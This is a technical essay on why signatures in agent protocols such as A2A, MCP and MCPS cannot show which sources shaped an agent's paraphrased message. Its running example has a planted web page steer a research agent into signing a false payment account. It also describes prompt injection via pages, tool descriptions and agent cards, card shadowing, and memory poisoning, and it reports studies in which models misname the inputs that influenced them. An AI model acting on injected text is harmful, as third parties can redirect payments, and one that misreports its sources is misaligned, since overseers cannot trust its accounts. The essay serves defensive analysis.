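# Why signed agent messages do not show where paraphrased content came from

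## What is signed when agents exchange messages, and what does a paraphrase change?

A digital signature is a value that a sender computes from a secret key and the exact bytes of a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signatures have long shown who issued a document and that nobody has changed it since. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks and write to one another, now sign some of their messages too. But an agent often summarises or paraphrases what it read, then signs the result. The signature covers the new words but does not show which text the agent based them on.

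### Agents and the protocols that connect them

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model itself only produces text, so to use a tool, such as a web search or a database query, it writes a request. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model can draw on when it produces its next words. The model then calls another tool, sends a message, or stops.

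The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that connects an agent to tools and data sources. The project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a sample call in JSON, a text format that stores data as names and values. The call names a tool, "search", and passes it one argument, "otters". Whatever text the search returns goes into the agent's context. The project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, so a great deal of outside text reaches agents this way.

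Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists the four objects that A2A standardises: a card that describes an agent and how to reach it, a task, a message, and an artifact, which is whatever the task produced. A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The caller sees its card and the progress of the task, but not its tools, memory, model or plan.

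The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* uses a car repair shop run by AI agents to show how the two protocols divide the work. A mechanic agent uses MCP to look up a fault code in a repair manual, then uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. The manual may well have determined which part the mechanic asks for, but the supplier's agent receives only the question.

### Why agents restate what they read

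Agents sometimes forward every document they read, but several things discourage this, mainly that context is scarce. In the usual language model design, every token (a word or piece of a word) can attend to every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of pairs. Anthropic also describes "context rot", in which models get worse at recalling what is in their context as it grows.

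Developers therefore build agents to condense information. In one common arrangement, a lead agent hands parts of a job to subagents. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens in its search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. In compaction, a single agent on a long task summarises its own history and starts again from the summary. Some systems also delete old tool results from the context, on the reasoning that the agent has already used them. By the time such an agent writes to another agent, its context may no longer contain the document its message is based on.

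Derived text is text made by summarising, paraphrasing, translating or combining earlier text. An intermediary agent reads content from one party and passes a version of it to another.

### The Acme example

Suppose a company uses two agents to handle purchases from a supplier called Acme. A research agent keeps track of supplier details and a payments agent pays the invoices. The research agent tells the payments agent "Acme's payment account is now 4471" and signs the message.

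In history one, the research agent reads a notice signed by Acme. In history two, it reads a web page that a stranger planted, and 4471 is the stranger's account. The research agent then writes exactly the same sentence in both histories. If the payments agent acts on it, Acme gets the money in history one and the stranger gets it in history two.

### What a digital signature is

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. In the notation of MIT's *Digital Signatures* (2023), a set of course notes, they are:

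- **Key generation**, Gen(λ) → (sk, vk). The input λ is a number that sets the level of security. The output is a secret signing key sk, which the signer keeps, and a public verification key vk, which anyone may have.
- **Signing**, Sign(sk, m) → σ. From the secret key and a message m, the algorithm computes a signature σ.
- **Verification**, Ver(vk, m, σ) → 1 or 0. From the public key, the message and the signature, the algorithm accepts (1) or rejects (0).

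The scheme is correct if Ver(vk, m, Sign(sk, m)) = 1 for every message m and every key pair (sk, vk) that Gen produces, so honest signatures always pass. The message is a string of bits. None of the three algorithms takes a separate input describing how the signer came to write m.

Correctness is easy to achieve, since a verifier that accepted everything would be correct. Preventing forgeries is harder, and the standard requirement is called *existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack*, or EUF-CMA. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) worked out what this should mean in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. In their definition, the attacker may ask the real signer to sign any messages he likes, and may choose each one after studying the signatures he has already received. Their example of such a signer is a notary public, who has to sign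 more or less whatever people bring. A scheme is secure if the attacker still almost never manages to produce a valid signature on even one new message, including a nonsensical one.

Formally, the requirement is a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the honest signer:

1. The challenger runs Gen(λ) and gives vk to the attacker.
2. The attacker sends messages m₁, m₂, …, m_q one at a time, and receives σᵢ = Sign(sk, mᵢ) for each before choosing the next.
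3. The attacker outputs a pair (m\*, σ\*).
4. The attacker wins if Ver(vk, m\*, σ\*) = 1 and m\* is not among m₁, …, m_q.

The scheme is EUF-CMA secure if, for every efficient attacker,

Pr[Ver(vk, m\*, σ\*) = 1 and m\* ∉ {m₁, …, m_q}] ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. "Efficient" means that the attacker's running time, and so the number q of signatures he can request, grows no faster than some polynomial in λ.

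The condition that m\* must be new is important for agents. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a person who gets the real signer to sign a message has not forged anything, just as someone who passes round a genuine handwritten signature is not a forger. The stranger in history two is in much the same position, because he wanted the research agent to sign a certain sentence and it did. The signature is genuine, and the scheme has done everything its definition requires.

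### Hashes and canonical form

A signer usually computes a hash of the message, a short string of fixed length, and signs that instead of the whole message. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a message of almost any length into 256 bits. According to the US government's Secure Hash Standard, *FIPS PUB 180*, it is computationally infeasible to find two different messages with the same hash, and any change to a message will very probably change the hash.

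GIGAcalculator's *SHA-256 Generator* gives an example in which two sentences differ by one letter in one word. The hashes, in hexadecimal, begin as follows:

| Input | Start of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d780… |
| The quick brown fox jumps over tha lazy dog | 77125ec2f977a6… |

A slight rewording changes the hash as thoroughly as a complete rewrite would, so a reader cannot tell from the two hashes that the inputs were nearly the same.

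To sign a message m with a hash function h, the signer computes Sign(sk, h(m)). The verifier hashes the message it received and checks the signature against that hash. MIT sketches why this is safe. Suppose an attacker forges a signature on a new message. If that message has the same hash as one the signer signed, the attacker has found two inputs with the same hash, which should be infeasible. If its hash is new, the attacker has forged a signature in the underlying scheme, which should also be infeasible.

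This sensitivity to every byte causes trouble with structured data. A request to refund 12,000 cents on order 81 can take either of these forms:

- `{"amount": 12000, "order": 81}`
- `{"order":81,"amount":12000}`

A program that reads JSON treats these as the same request, but SHA-256 produces a different hash for each, so a signature over one will fail on the other. Canonicalization solves this by having both sides convert the data to a single agreed form before hashing. The RFC Editor's *RFC 8785* defines such a form for JSON. It sorts the names, sets the format of numbers and strings, and removes optional spaces, so both versions of the refund request become `{"amount":12000,"order":81}`.

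Canonicalization removes only differences in layout. "Acme's payment account is now 4471" and "Acme now takes payment at account 4471" are still different strings with different hashes. A rule that merged them would have to decide when two sentences mean the same thing, which sorting and trimming cannot do. Programs can also interpret the same string differently. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages that carry evidence for their claims, notes that one standard function reads the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1, while the resolver in macOS reads it as 127.0.0.1.

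In history one, Acme signed its notice, and anyone with Acme's public key could verify that signature against the notice. The research agent then paraphrased the notice in its own sentence. Acme's signature does not verify against that sentence, because it has a different hash. So the research agent signed with its own key, and the payments agent received a message with one valid signature, the research agent's. If the research agent had forwarded the notice intact, Acme's signature would have arrived with it and would still have verified.

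### Four meanings of "where did this come from?"

A payments agent, or the person responsible for it, might ask where the sentence about Acme came from and mean any of four things.

The research agent sent the message in both histories, and its signature is good evidence of this as long as nobody else can use its key.

Nobody has altered the message in either history, and the signature is again good evidence of that, but only for the period since signing. If the research agent had misread 4417 as 4471 in Acme's notice and then signed a message containing the wrong number, the signature would still verify.

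*Who authorised it?* The sender and the authoriser are often different parties. Ghosh describes an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order and adds that Alice approved refunds of up to $200. The first agent's signature shows that it made the request, but Alice's approval is only the agent's claim unless a separate record of it comes with the message. In the Acme case, even if a manager did give the research agent the job of reporting changes to supplier details, that permission would hold in both histories and would not make the account number correct.

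*What shaped its content?* Acme's notice did in history one, and the stranger's page did in history two. The money depends on this question, which is the only one of the four whose answer differs between the two histories.

The questions about sending and alteration concern the *provenance of bytes*, meaning who produced or signed an exact string and whether it has changed since. The question about content concerns the *provenance of meaning*, meaning which sources shaped what a text says, so that different sources would have led to a different message. If Acme's notice had given account 5820, the research agent would presumably have written 5820. That dependence makes the notice a source of the sentence, even if the two share almost no words.

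The test has to apply to sources taken together. If the research agent had read two notices that both gave 4471, changing only one might not have changed what it wrote, even though the sentence would depend on the pair.

Either kind of provenance can change without the other. If the research agent rewords its sentence and signs it again, the string and signature are new, but the content still comes from Acme's notice. In histories one and two, the string is the same but the content comes from different sources.

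The difference would matter even if strangers could only publish false statements, but they can also attempt *prompt injection*, which means placing text in content that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. The page in history two might just state a false account number, or it might also tell any agent that reads it to report the change to whoever handles payments. Ghosh observes that a web page, an email or a tool result can each steer an agent in this way, and that once one agent accepts a false claim, it becomes a premise for every later agent. The payments agent receives a short factual sentence from a fellow agent, with a valid signature. It may never open the stranger's page, which it might distrust if it did.

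## What do signatures in A2A, MCP and related schemes prove?

The Acme example assumed that the research agent signs its messages. A2A supports signatures on the file in which an agent describes itself, but not on messages. MCP controls access with tokens and doesn't sign messages either. A company that wants signed messages has to add another scheme, such as MCPS, a proposal written for MCP, or HTTP Message Signatures, which work for any web traffic.

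### A2A's signed Agent Cards

In A2A, the agent that asks for work is the client and the agent that does it is the server. Before the client can make contact, it needs the server's Agent Card, a JSON file that gives the agent's name, skills, network addresses and login requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every server to make a card available but makes signing it optional.

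A false card can do a lot of damage because the client usually has nothing else to rely on. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for users of the AG2 agent framework, an attacker can, for example, send the client's calls to another host, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the network address. If an attacker did this to the payments agent's card, the research agent would send the attacker its messages about Acme.

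The server's operator holds the private key and signs the card in five steps:

1. Remove the `signatures` field, since a signature cannot cover itself, and drop fields that hold only default values.
2. Put the rest into the canonical form of RFC 8785.
3. Write a short header that names the algorithm and the key. The header may also give a web address where clients can fetch the public key.
4. Encode the header and the card in base64url, a way of writing any data in plain letters and digits, join them with a dot, and sign the result.
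5. Add the header and the signature to the card.

In symbols, with B for the encoding and ‖ for joining strings, the signature is

σ = Sign(sk, B(header) ‖ "." ‖ B(canonical card)).

The first step has exceptions. Required fields stay even when they are empty, and so do optional fields that the operator set on purpose. The specification includes an example with an empty description, an empty list of skills, an empty list of extensions, and two optional features set to false. Only the list of extensions goes, which leaves:

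`{"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":false,"streaming":false},"description":"","name":"Example Agent","skills":[]}`

Without this rule, one program might write out the empty list and another might omit it. The signature would then fail on a card that nobody had changed.

To check a card, the client reads the key's name from the header and gets the public key from either the address in the header or its own store of trusted keys. It then repeats the first two steps on the card it received and verifies the signature against the result.

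A stranger can write a false card, sign it with his own key and put that key's address in the header. If the client fetches the key from that address, the signature will verify. The client therefore also has to check that the key belongs to the organisation it meant to deal with. A store of known keys would settle this, but A2A makes the store optional. Ghumare likewise says that a signature protects the integrity of the card, and that the client must decide separately whether to give work to whoever holds the key.

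A signature also doesn't make the card's text safe to read. The card's descriptions go into the client agent's context, so they can carry a prompt injection, and a dishonest operator can sign a card that contains one. Many clients may not check signatures. In AG2, for example, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately.

### A2A's unsigned messages

None of the eight possible fields in an A2A message holds a signature, and neither does any field of an artifact. The required message fields are an ID, the content, and a role, which shows only whether the message is going from client to server or from server to client.

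A2A relies on ordinary web security to identify agents. In production, agents must use encrypted connections. Clients should check the server's certificate, which ties its web address to a key, and they send login credentials with every request. The server must check those credentials. If the research agent contacts the payments agent this way, the payments agent can identify the caller, and the encryption prevents anyone on the network from changing the message in transit.

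But these protections end when the connection closes. After that, the payments agent has no signature on the message to show an auditor or pass on to a third agent. Its log might record that the research agent sent the message, but anyone who doubts the payments agent would have reason to doubt its log.

Two of the optional fields come closest to naming a source. `referenceTaskIds` lists related A2A tasks that the receiver may need for context, and `metadata` can hold anything the sender likes. The research agent could put the address of Acme's notice in `metadata`, but A2A doesn't define what that entry means and gives the receiver no way to check it.

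### MCP's access tokens

MCP uses OAuth, a family of standards that let a program use an account or service without knowing the owner's password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules, which apply when an agent reaches a tool over the web. The program that acts for the agent is the client, and the tool sits behind a server. A third party, the authorisation server, issues tokens:

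1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its authorisation server.
2. The client opens a browser page at the authorisation server, names the MCP server it wants to use, and the user approves.
3. The authorisation server returns a code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
4. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server in particular.

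The last check stops a dishonest server that receives a token from using it elsewhere. In the second step, the client generates a secret and sends only its hash. The client must reveal the secret to redeem the code, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it. If a response names the authorisation server it came from, the client must also check that name. This stops a malicious authorisation server from tricking the client into handing over a code from an honest one.

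Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such changes in the July 2026 release and notes that none is a new idea in OAuth. The changes make it clearer which server a client is dealing with and whose credentials it may use there.

The authorisation server issues a token before the client writes its request, so the token does not depend on what the request says. The client can attach the same token to a search for otters and to a request to change a file, as long as the user's permission covers both. It is also a *bearer* token, which means it works for whoever holds it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server. The client also gives its name and version in each request ("my-app", version 1.0, in the example from the Model Context Protocol release announcement), but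 anyone could write the same name.

The token travels only from client to server, so when the research agent searches the web through MCP, the result comes back without one. The encrypted connection identifies the server that returned the result, but MCP adds no signature from that server or from whoever wrote the page.

An MCP server that calls another service must not pass along the token it received and must obtain a separate one for that service. This prevents servers in a chain from reusing the client's token, but it also means that each service receives credentials only for its own step.

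All of this is optional. A tool that runs on the same computer as the agent usually skips it and takes its credentials from the local environment.

### MCPS: signing every message

Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes to fill the gap by signing every MCP message in both directions. He cites a scan of 518 production MCP servers, which found that 41% had no authentication. Sharif submitted the proposal as an individual Internet-Draft (latest version 01, 21 August 2026). An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The proposal is not an IETF standard.

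Each agent has a private key and a "passport", a file that links the matching public key to the agent's name and one server's web address. A Trust Authority signs the passport, much as a certificate authority vouches for a website. An agent may also sign its own passport, but receivers must then assign the lowest of five trust levels.

To sign a message m, the agent picks 16 random bytes, called a nonce, notes the time, and computes

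message_hash = SHA-256(canonical form of m)

σ = Sign(sk, canonical form of {message_hash, nonce, passport_id, timestamp}).

The sender attaches the nonce, time, passport number and signature to the message. The receiver checks the time, checks that it has not seen the nonce before, looks up the passport, recomputes the hash and verifies the signature.

The nonce and timestamp together prevent *replay*, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again. Suppose the research agent signs "Pay Acme's invoice 81". A copy of that message would also have a valid signature, so a payments agent that checked nothing else might pay twice. With MCPS, the payments agent rejects the copy because the nonce is a repeat. Storing every nonce forever would take more and more memory, so receivers also reject messages that are too old. The default limit is five minutes, plus one minute for clocks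 that disagree, and a receiver can delete a nonce after that.

MCPS also lets the author of a tool sign its definition. Agents read a tool's description to decide when and how to use it, so an attacker who can edit the description can insert instructions for the agent. The signature covers the tool's name, description and inputs. Clients should keep a hash of each definition and compare it on every connection to detect changes made after the user has come to trust the tool.

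Sharif acknowledges that a dishonest operator can sign a poisoned tool definition, and the signature will be valid. He writes that "Provenance proves WHO, not safety," and by provenance he means the provenance of bytes.

The draft also needs work. Agents negotiate MCPS during an opening exchange called `initialize`, but the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol retired that exchange three weeks before the latest version of the draft. The check against an attacker who quietly switches MCPS off relies on the same exchange. Two of the trust rules also conflict. Trust level 1 is supposed to accept a passport from any Trust Authority, but another rule drops a passport to level 0 unless the receiver trusts an authority somewhere in its chain. These problems look fixable, but a company could not add the draft to the current version of MCP without changes.

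Suppose someone does fix it, and the research agent uses MCPS both to search the web and to write to the payments agent. In history two, the search server signs the result containing the stranger's page, and the research agent signs its sentence about account 4471. Both signatures verify. The second signature covers a hash of the sentence, a nonce, a passport number and a time. MCPS does not require the research agent to mention the search result or its signature, and the draft defines no field for either.

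### What signed messages achieve

Signed messages are still a considerable improvement. Without authentication, anyone who can reach the payments agent over the network can pretend to be the research agent and send it "Acme's payment account is now 4471". With MCPS, an attacker needs either the research agent's private key or a way to make the research agent write that sentence. The attacker also cannot alter a genuine message in transit or resend an old one.

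Signatures also help after something goes wrong. If money goes to the wrong account, the company can show that the message was signed with the research agent's key, and roughly when, even if that agent's operator denies it. Investigators then know which agent's records to check. Sharif notes that this kind of evidence may have legal consequences, and that companies should decide how long to keep it.

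### HTTP Message Signatures

Sharif's idea of adding a signature alongside an existing message comes from HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), which Backman, Richer and Sporny published through the IETF in February 2024. HTTP is the protocol that browsers and most agents use to send requests over the web. An HTTP request has a method (such as POST, for sending data), an address, named headers, and usually a body that holds the content. RFC 9421 lets the sender choose which of these parts to sign.

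The sender first writes the chosen parts into a text called the signature base, with one part on each line. For a message to the payments agent it might look like this:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": payments.example.com
"content-digest": sha-256=:…:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "content-digest");created=1796428800;nonce="b3k2";keyid="research-agent"
```

The last line lists the signed parts, the time, a nonce and the name of the key. The sender signs the whole text and puts the signature in a header. The receiver rebuilds the text from the request and verifies the signature against it.

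The signature covers the body only through `content-digest`, a header that contains the body's hash. If the sender leaves that header out of the list of signed parts, an attacker can replace the body and the signature will still verify. The receiver therefore has to check which parts the signature covers and that the hash matches the body. MCP's July 2026 release makes this easy to get wrong because it copies the name of the requested tool into a separate header. A signature over that header alone would show that an agent called "search" but not what it searched for. The nonce is also optional, and it prevents replay only if the receiver records the nonces it has received.

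RFC 9421 has one feature that links two messages, which lets a server include parts of a request in the signature on its response. A search server could use this to prove that it returned a certain page in reply to a certain query. But the research agent's later message to the payments agent is a new request, and the standard has no field for listing what the sender read before writing it.

### Credentials for acting on someone's behalf

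None of the message signatures described so far shows that a person agreed to what the agent is doing. In the refund example, the first agent claimed that Alice had approved the refund, but its signature on the request does not prove that she had.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a credential for this purpose. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with three tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, links the two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. If the first agent sent a delegation token with its request, the second could check for itself that Alice had given permission and that the $120 refund was within her $200 limit. If an agent changed the limit to $2,000, the token's signature would no longer be valid.

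Agents often pass work on to other agents, so permission may have to pass through several of them. OAuth's token exchange standard already supports this. An agent gives its token to an authorisation server and receives a new one for the next service. The new token can record who is acting now and who acted earlier. This record is a list of parties who acted for one another, not a history of the message. It would include the research agent and the manager it works for, but not the stranger or Acme, which never asked the research agent to do anything.

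In A2A, an agent that needs approval during a task can pause and ask the client, and a client that is itself an agent can pass the request up to its own client. Ghumare stresses that pausing to ask does not itself grant permission, and that an approval given for one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. The credential should also reach the agent outside the A2A conversation, since every agent in the chain could otherwise read it. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a user agreed to buy, apply a similar idea to purchases.

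Delegation would make theft harder in the Acme case if the payments agent accepted changes to account numbers only from agents with permission to report them. But the research agent would have that permission in both histories.

### Standards work in 2026

The Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 acknowledges that MCP's authorisation was designed for a person using a browser. The caller is now often an agent running in a data centre for a user who is not present, and it may start other agents that should have fewer permissions than it has. Many MCP servers make do with pasted keys and long-lived tokens, which are valuable to a thief.

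The project plans to fix this with existing standards. The first is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the client uses a private key to sign a small proof for each request. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. Someone who steals only the token can no longer use it. The proof does not cover the body of the request, so DPoP ties a token to a client without signing what the client writes.

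The Model Context Protocol roadmap also includes workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity with credentials from the system that runs it instead of a key that someone pastes in. Other items include token exchange and a way for companies to control agents' access through their existing login systems. Two IETF working groups are developing the underlying standards. One works on OAuth, and the other, WIMSE, works on how programs identify themselves across different systems.

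Similarly, a February 2026 concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth, could apply to the identity and authorisation of software agents.

This work should better identify who is calling and who gave permission. It covers agents and the people they act for, not the sources of a message's content, so an agent could meet every one of these standards and still base its message on a stranger's web page.

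### The schemes compared

The table compares the schemes on the four questions about where a message came from. The last column lists the part of each scheme that comes closest to identifying a source.

| Scheme | Who sent it? | Has anyone altered it? | Who authorised it? | What shaped its content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A signed card | Shows which key signed the card. Messages rely on the connection and login credentials. | Covers the card only. | No. Approval happens outside the signature. | No source field. Messages have free-form metadata and a list of related tasks, both unsigned. |
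| MCP authorisation | Shows that the caller holds a valid token. | No. Only the encrypted connection protects the message. | Shows what access the token grants. | No. The token exists before the request and does not depend on its content. |
| MCPS | Shows which agent's key signed the message. | Covers the whole message. | In part. A passport can list abilities that a Trust Authority granted. | No source field. The signature covers a hash of the message, a nonce, a passport number and a time. |
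| HTTP Message Signatures | Shows which key signed the request or response. | Covers the parts the sender chose, and the body only through its hash. | No. | No source field. A response can be tied to the request it answers. |
| Delegation token | Identifies the agent that has permission. | Covers the token only. | Yes. It names the user, the agent and the limits. | No. It describes people, agents and permissions. |

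## Why can a valid signature not show where an idea came from?

None of the schemes compared above has a field for a message's sources. A scheme could add one, but the signing algorithm would still receive only a key and a message. If an agent could write the same message after reading either of two sources, the signature can't show which one it read.

### The argument step by step

A history is everything that happened before the research agent signed, including what it read. In the first Acme history, H₁, the agent read Acme's notice. In the second, H₂, it read the stranger's page. Both histories end with the same sentence, m.

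1. The agent computes σ = Sign(sk, m). Some schemes also mix in random bits, which the signer draws afresh without regard to what the agent read.
2. The key and the message are the same in both histories, and the random bits have the same distribution. The signature therefore has the same distribution too: Pr[σ | m, H₁] = Pr[σ | m, H₂].
3. Suppose the payments agent runs a test T on the public key, the message and the signature, and T outputs either "Acme" or "stranger". Since its inputs have the same distribution in both histories, so does its output.
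4. A test that outputs "stranger" in 90% of cases like history two must therefore also output "stranger" in 90% of cases like history one.

This argument doesn't assume that computing power is limited, as the unforgeability of signatures does. Even a receiver with unlimited computing power or the research agent's secret key couldn't tell where the idea came from, because the signed message would be the same either way. Longer keys and newer algorithms therefore don't help.

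The argument assumes that the message is the only input to the signing step that depends on the source. A company could give the research agent two keys, one for text drawn from signed notices and one for everything else. The signature would then depend on the source too. But to choose the right key, the system would already need information about where the text came from.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, reached a similar result for agents that save notes and act on them later, using a small formal model and a computer search of all its possible states. If the agent decides whether to trust a note from its wording, or from a record of ancestry that depends on the wording, the search finds a case where the agent stores an untrusted page, paraphrases it, and acts on the paraphrase. The model has only three memory slots and at most two sessions, but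 one such case is enough to show that a trust rule is unsafe.

### What the wording adds

Real histories rarely make a given sentence equally likely, so the sentence itself is often evidence. Bayes' rule gives its weight. Call a history "planted" if the research agent read a stranger's page about Acme's account, and "clean" if it did not. Then

Pr[planted | m, σ] / Pr[clean | m, σ] = (Pr[planted] / Pr[clean]) × (Pr[m | planted] / Pr[m | clean]) × (Pr[σ | m, planted] / Pr[σ | m, clean]).

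The left side is the odds of a planted page after the payments agent sees the signed message. The right side contains the odds beforehand, a ratio for the wording and a ratio for the signature. The signature ratio is 1, by the second step of the argument.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the research agent finds a planted page on 2% of the occasions when it checks Acme's details. It writes "Acme's payment account is now 4471" 60% of the time after a planted page, and 1% of the time otherwise, since suppliers seldom change accounts. In 10,000 checks:

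| | Checks | Times the agent writes the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page | 200 | 120 |
| No planted page | 9,800 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 218 |

When the payments agent receives the sentence, the probability of a planted page rises from 2% to about 55% (120/218), because the wording is 60 times as likely after a planted page as without one. A valid signature doesn't change this probability if the payments agent already knew who sent the message.

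A valid signature helps a payments agent that is unsure who sent a message, because it practically rules out an impostor. But the signature may provide no evidence about where the idea in the message came from.

The wording can also be useless as evidence of the source. If a genuine notice from Acme leads to the same sentence 60% of the time, as often as a planted page does, the sentence does not help the payments agent decide which one it came from. A stranger who closely imitates Acme's notices is trying to cause this. A later section covers the separate problem of guessing a source from distinctive wording.

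Later signatures do not help. Suppose the payments agent restates the sentence for a bank's agent and signs the new version. That version can keep or lose evidence about the source that was in the original wording, but it cannot add any unless the payments agent has learned something else about the source.

### Signing a statement about sources

Having the research agent name its source in the signed message, for example "source: notice from Acme", does not solve the problem. The signature would stop anyone from changing the source field unnoticed, but the stranger can put Acme's name at the top of his page or include an instruction to cite Acme. The research agent would then write the same source field in both histories. The field is part of the message, so the argument about the shorter message still applies.

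Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, worked out a logic for statements of this kind. They write A | B for "A quoting B" and define it by

(A | B) says s ≡ A says (B says s).

If A says that B said s, B may never have said it, since A could be mistaken or lying. To conclude that B did say it, the receiver needs to know that A *speaks for* B, which means that anything A says counts as if B had said it. B can give A that authority, and so can someone who already speaks for B. Acme has not given it to the research agent. If it had, history two would be worse, because the stranger's account number would count as Acme's own statement.

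A signed source field is therefore good evidence that the agent gave this account of its sources, but the receiver must still decide whether to believe it. In Ghosh's PCM protocol, a claim that rests only on the agent's own report gets the result "unproven", and the receiver is supposed to treat it as testimony.

Established standards for signed statements have the same limit. Verifiable credentials are signed digital counterparts of documents such as driving licences. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) says that verifying a credential does not imply that its claims are true. The data model was a full W3C web standard by May 2025 (W3C, *Verifiable Credentials Overview*, 2025). IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* describes public logs of signed statements and warns that issuers can make false statements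 by accident or on purpose. An entry in the log proves only that the issuer produced the statement.

An agent's testimony about its source can still be valuable. A source field that names Acme multiplies the odds of a planted page by how often the agent names Acme after reading the stranger's page, divided by how often it names Acme after reading Acme's notice. If those rates were 5% and 95%, the odds would fall by a factor of 19. The field's value depends on how reliably agents report their sources, including when someone is trying to fool them.

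### Can an honest agent get its sources wrong?

Even an honest agent can name the wrong source, because it can only report what it believes its source to be. If the stranger's page passes for a notice from Acme, the agent will name Acme as its source. It can also lose track of its sources when it compresses its context, or misjudge which of several documents influenced its message.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues measured this kind of misjudgement in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026). They asked models a question with a user's suggested answer, then asked it four more times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but no more than once in the four reruns. It counted as non-influential if the model did not adopt it, or if the model also gave the suggested answer in at least three of the reruns. Each model had to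 end its original reply with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none".

Nine of the eleven leading models named influential suggestions in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the non-influential ones, while GPT-5.5 named 55% and 23%, respectively. A mention by GPT-5 mini therefore multiplies the odds that a suggestion was influential by only about 1.1 (71/65), and a mention by GPT-5.5 by about 2.4 (55/23).

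Training can make models considerably better at naming the suggestions that influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on their own answers, correcting only the final line to match the reruns. Before training, one model with eight billion parameters omitted every influential suggestion in its test. After training, it omitted 14% of them and wrongly named 14% of the other suggestions, which gives a factor of about 6 (86% divided by 14%).

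The trained Qwen models did worse when the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information. When the influential one was another AI's answer, the models named it in only 8–9% of cases. This is worrying because agents often rely on each other's answers. The questions had short answers, though, and an agent working from long documents might do better or worse.

Citations have a similar weakness. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually used. A model that already has an answer can look for a passage that supports it and cite that, which would make the citation correct but not faithful.

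Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be changed. A model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. They copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, but three search agents trained from it did no better.

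Long-running agents can also lose track of sources in memory. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model that confuses its own output with what a user wrote may cite its own inventions as facts from the user. Memory software can also remove the source before the agent reads the note. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that one memory product, mem0, turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into a record that Alice had administrator access. An agent that later reads this record can report it honestly, with no way to tell that it began as a passing remark.

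### Does signing deter lies?

People and companies whose software signs for them are more careful about what they sign, because the owner of a key used to sign a false statement may have to pay for the damage. The IETF's log standard relies on this accountability. As long as issuers protect their keys, nobody can frame them for statements they did not issue.

But in history two the research agent restated a page that it took to be reliable, so it did not lie. Investigators can trace its signature to the agent and its operator, but not to the stranger who wrote the page, because he signed nothing. He may be impossible to find, and he has no reason to fear a signature that isn't his. If the payments agent restates the claim and signs it too, the second signature does not lead to him either.

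Deterrence can still reduce the danger indirectly. An operator who expects to be penalized for mistakes might stop the research agent from reading unknown websites. Suppose this cuts the rate of planted pages in the earlier example from 2% to 1%. The probability of a planted page, given that the payments agent has received the sentence, then falls from 55% to 38%. This improvement comes from the operator's precautions, and the payments agent can rely on it only if it has information about them.

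### Semantic laundering

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a related failure that can occur without an attacker, in which agent software treats a statement as better supported than it is because of the route it took.

They define the *warrant* of a proposition P as a pair,

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩,

where O is the set of observations that support P and I is the set of admissible rules that lead from those observations to P. A step increases warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. More persuasive reasoning from the same observations does not count.

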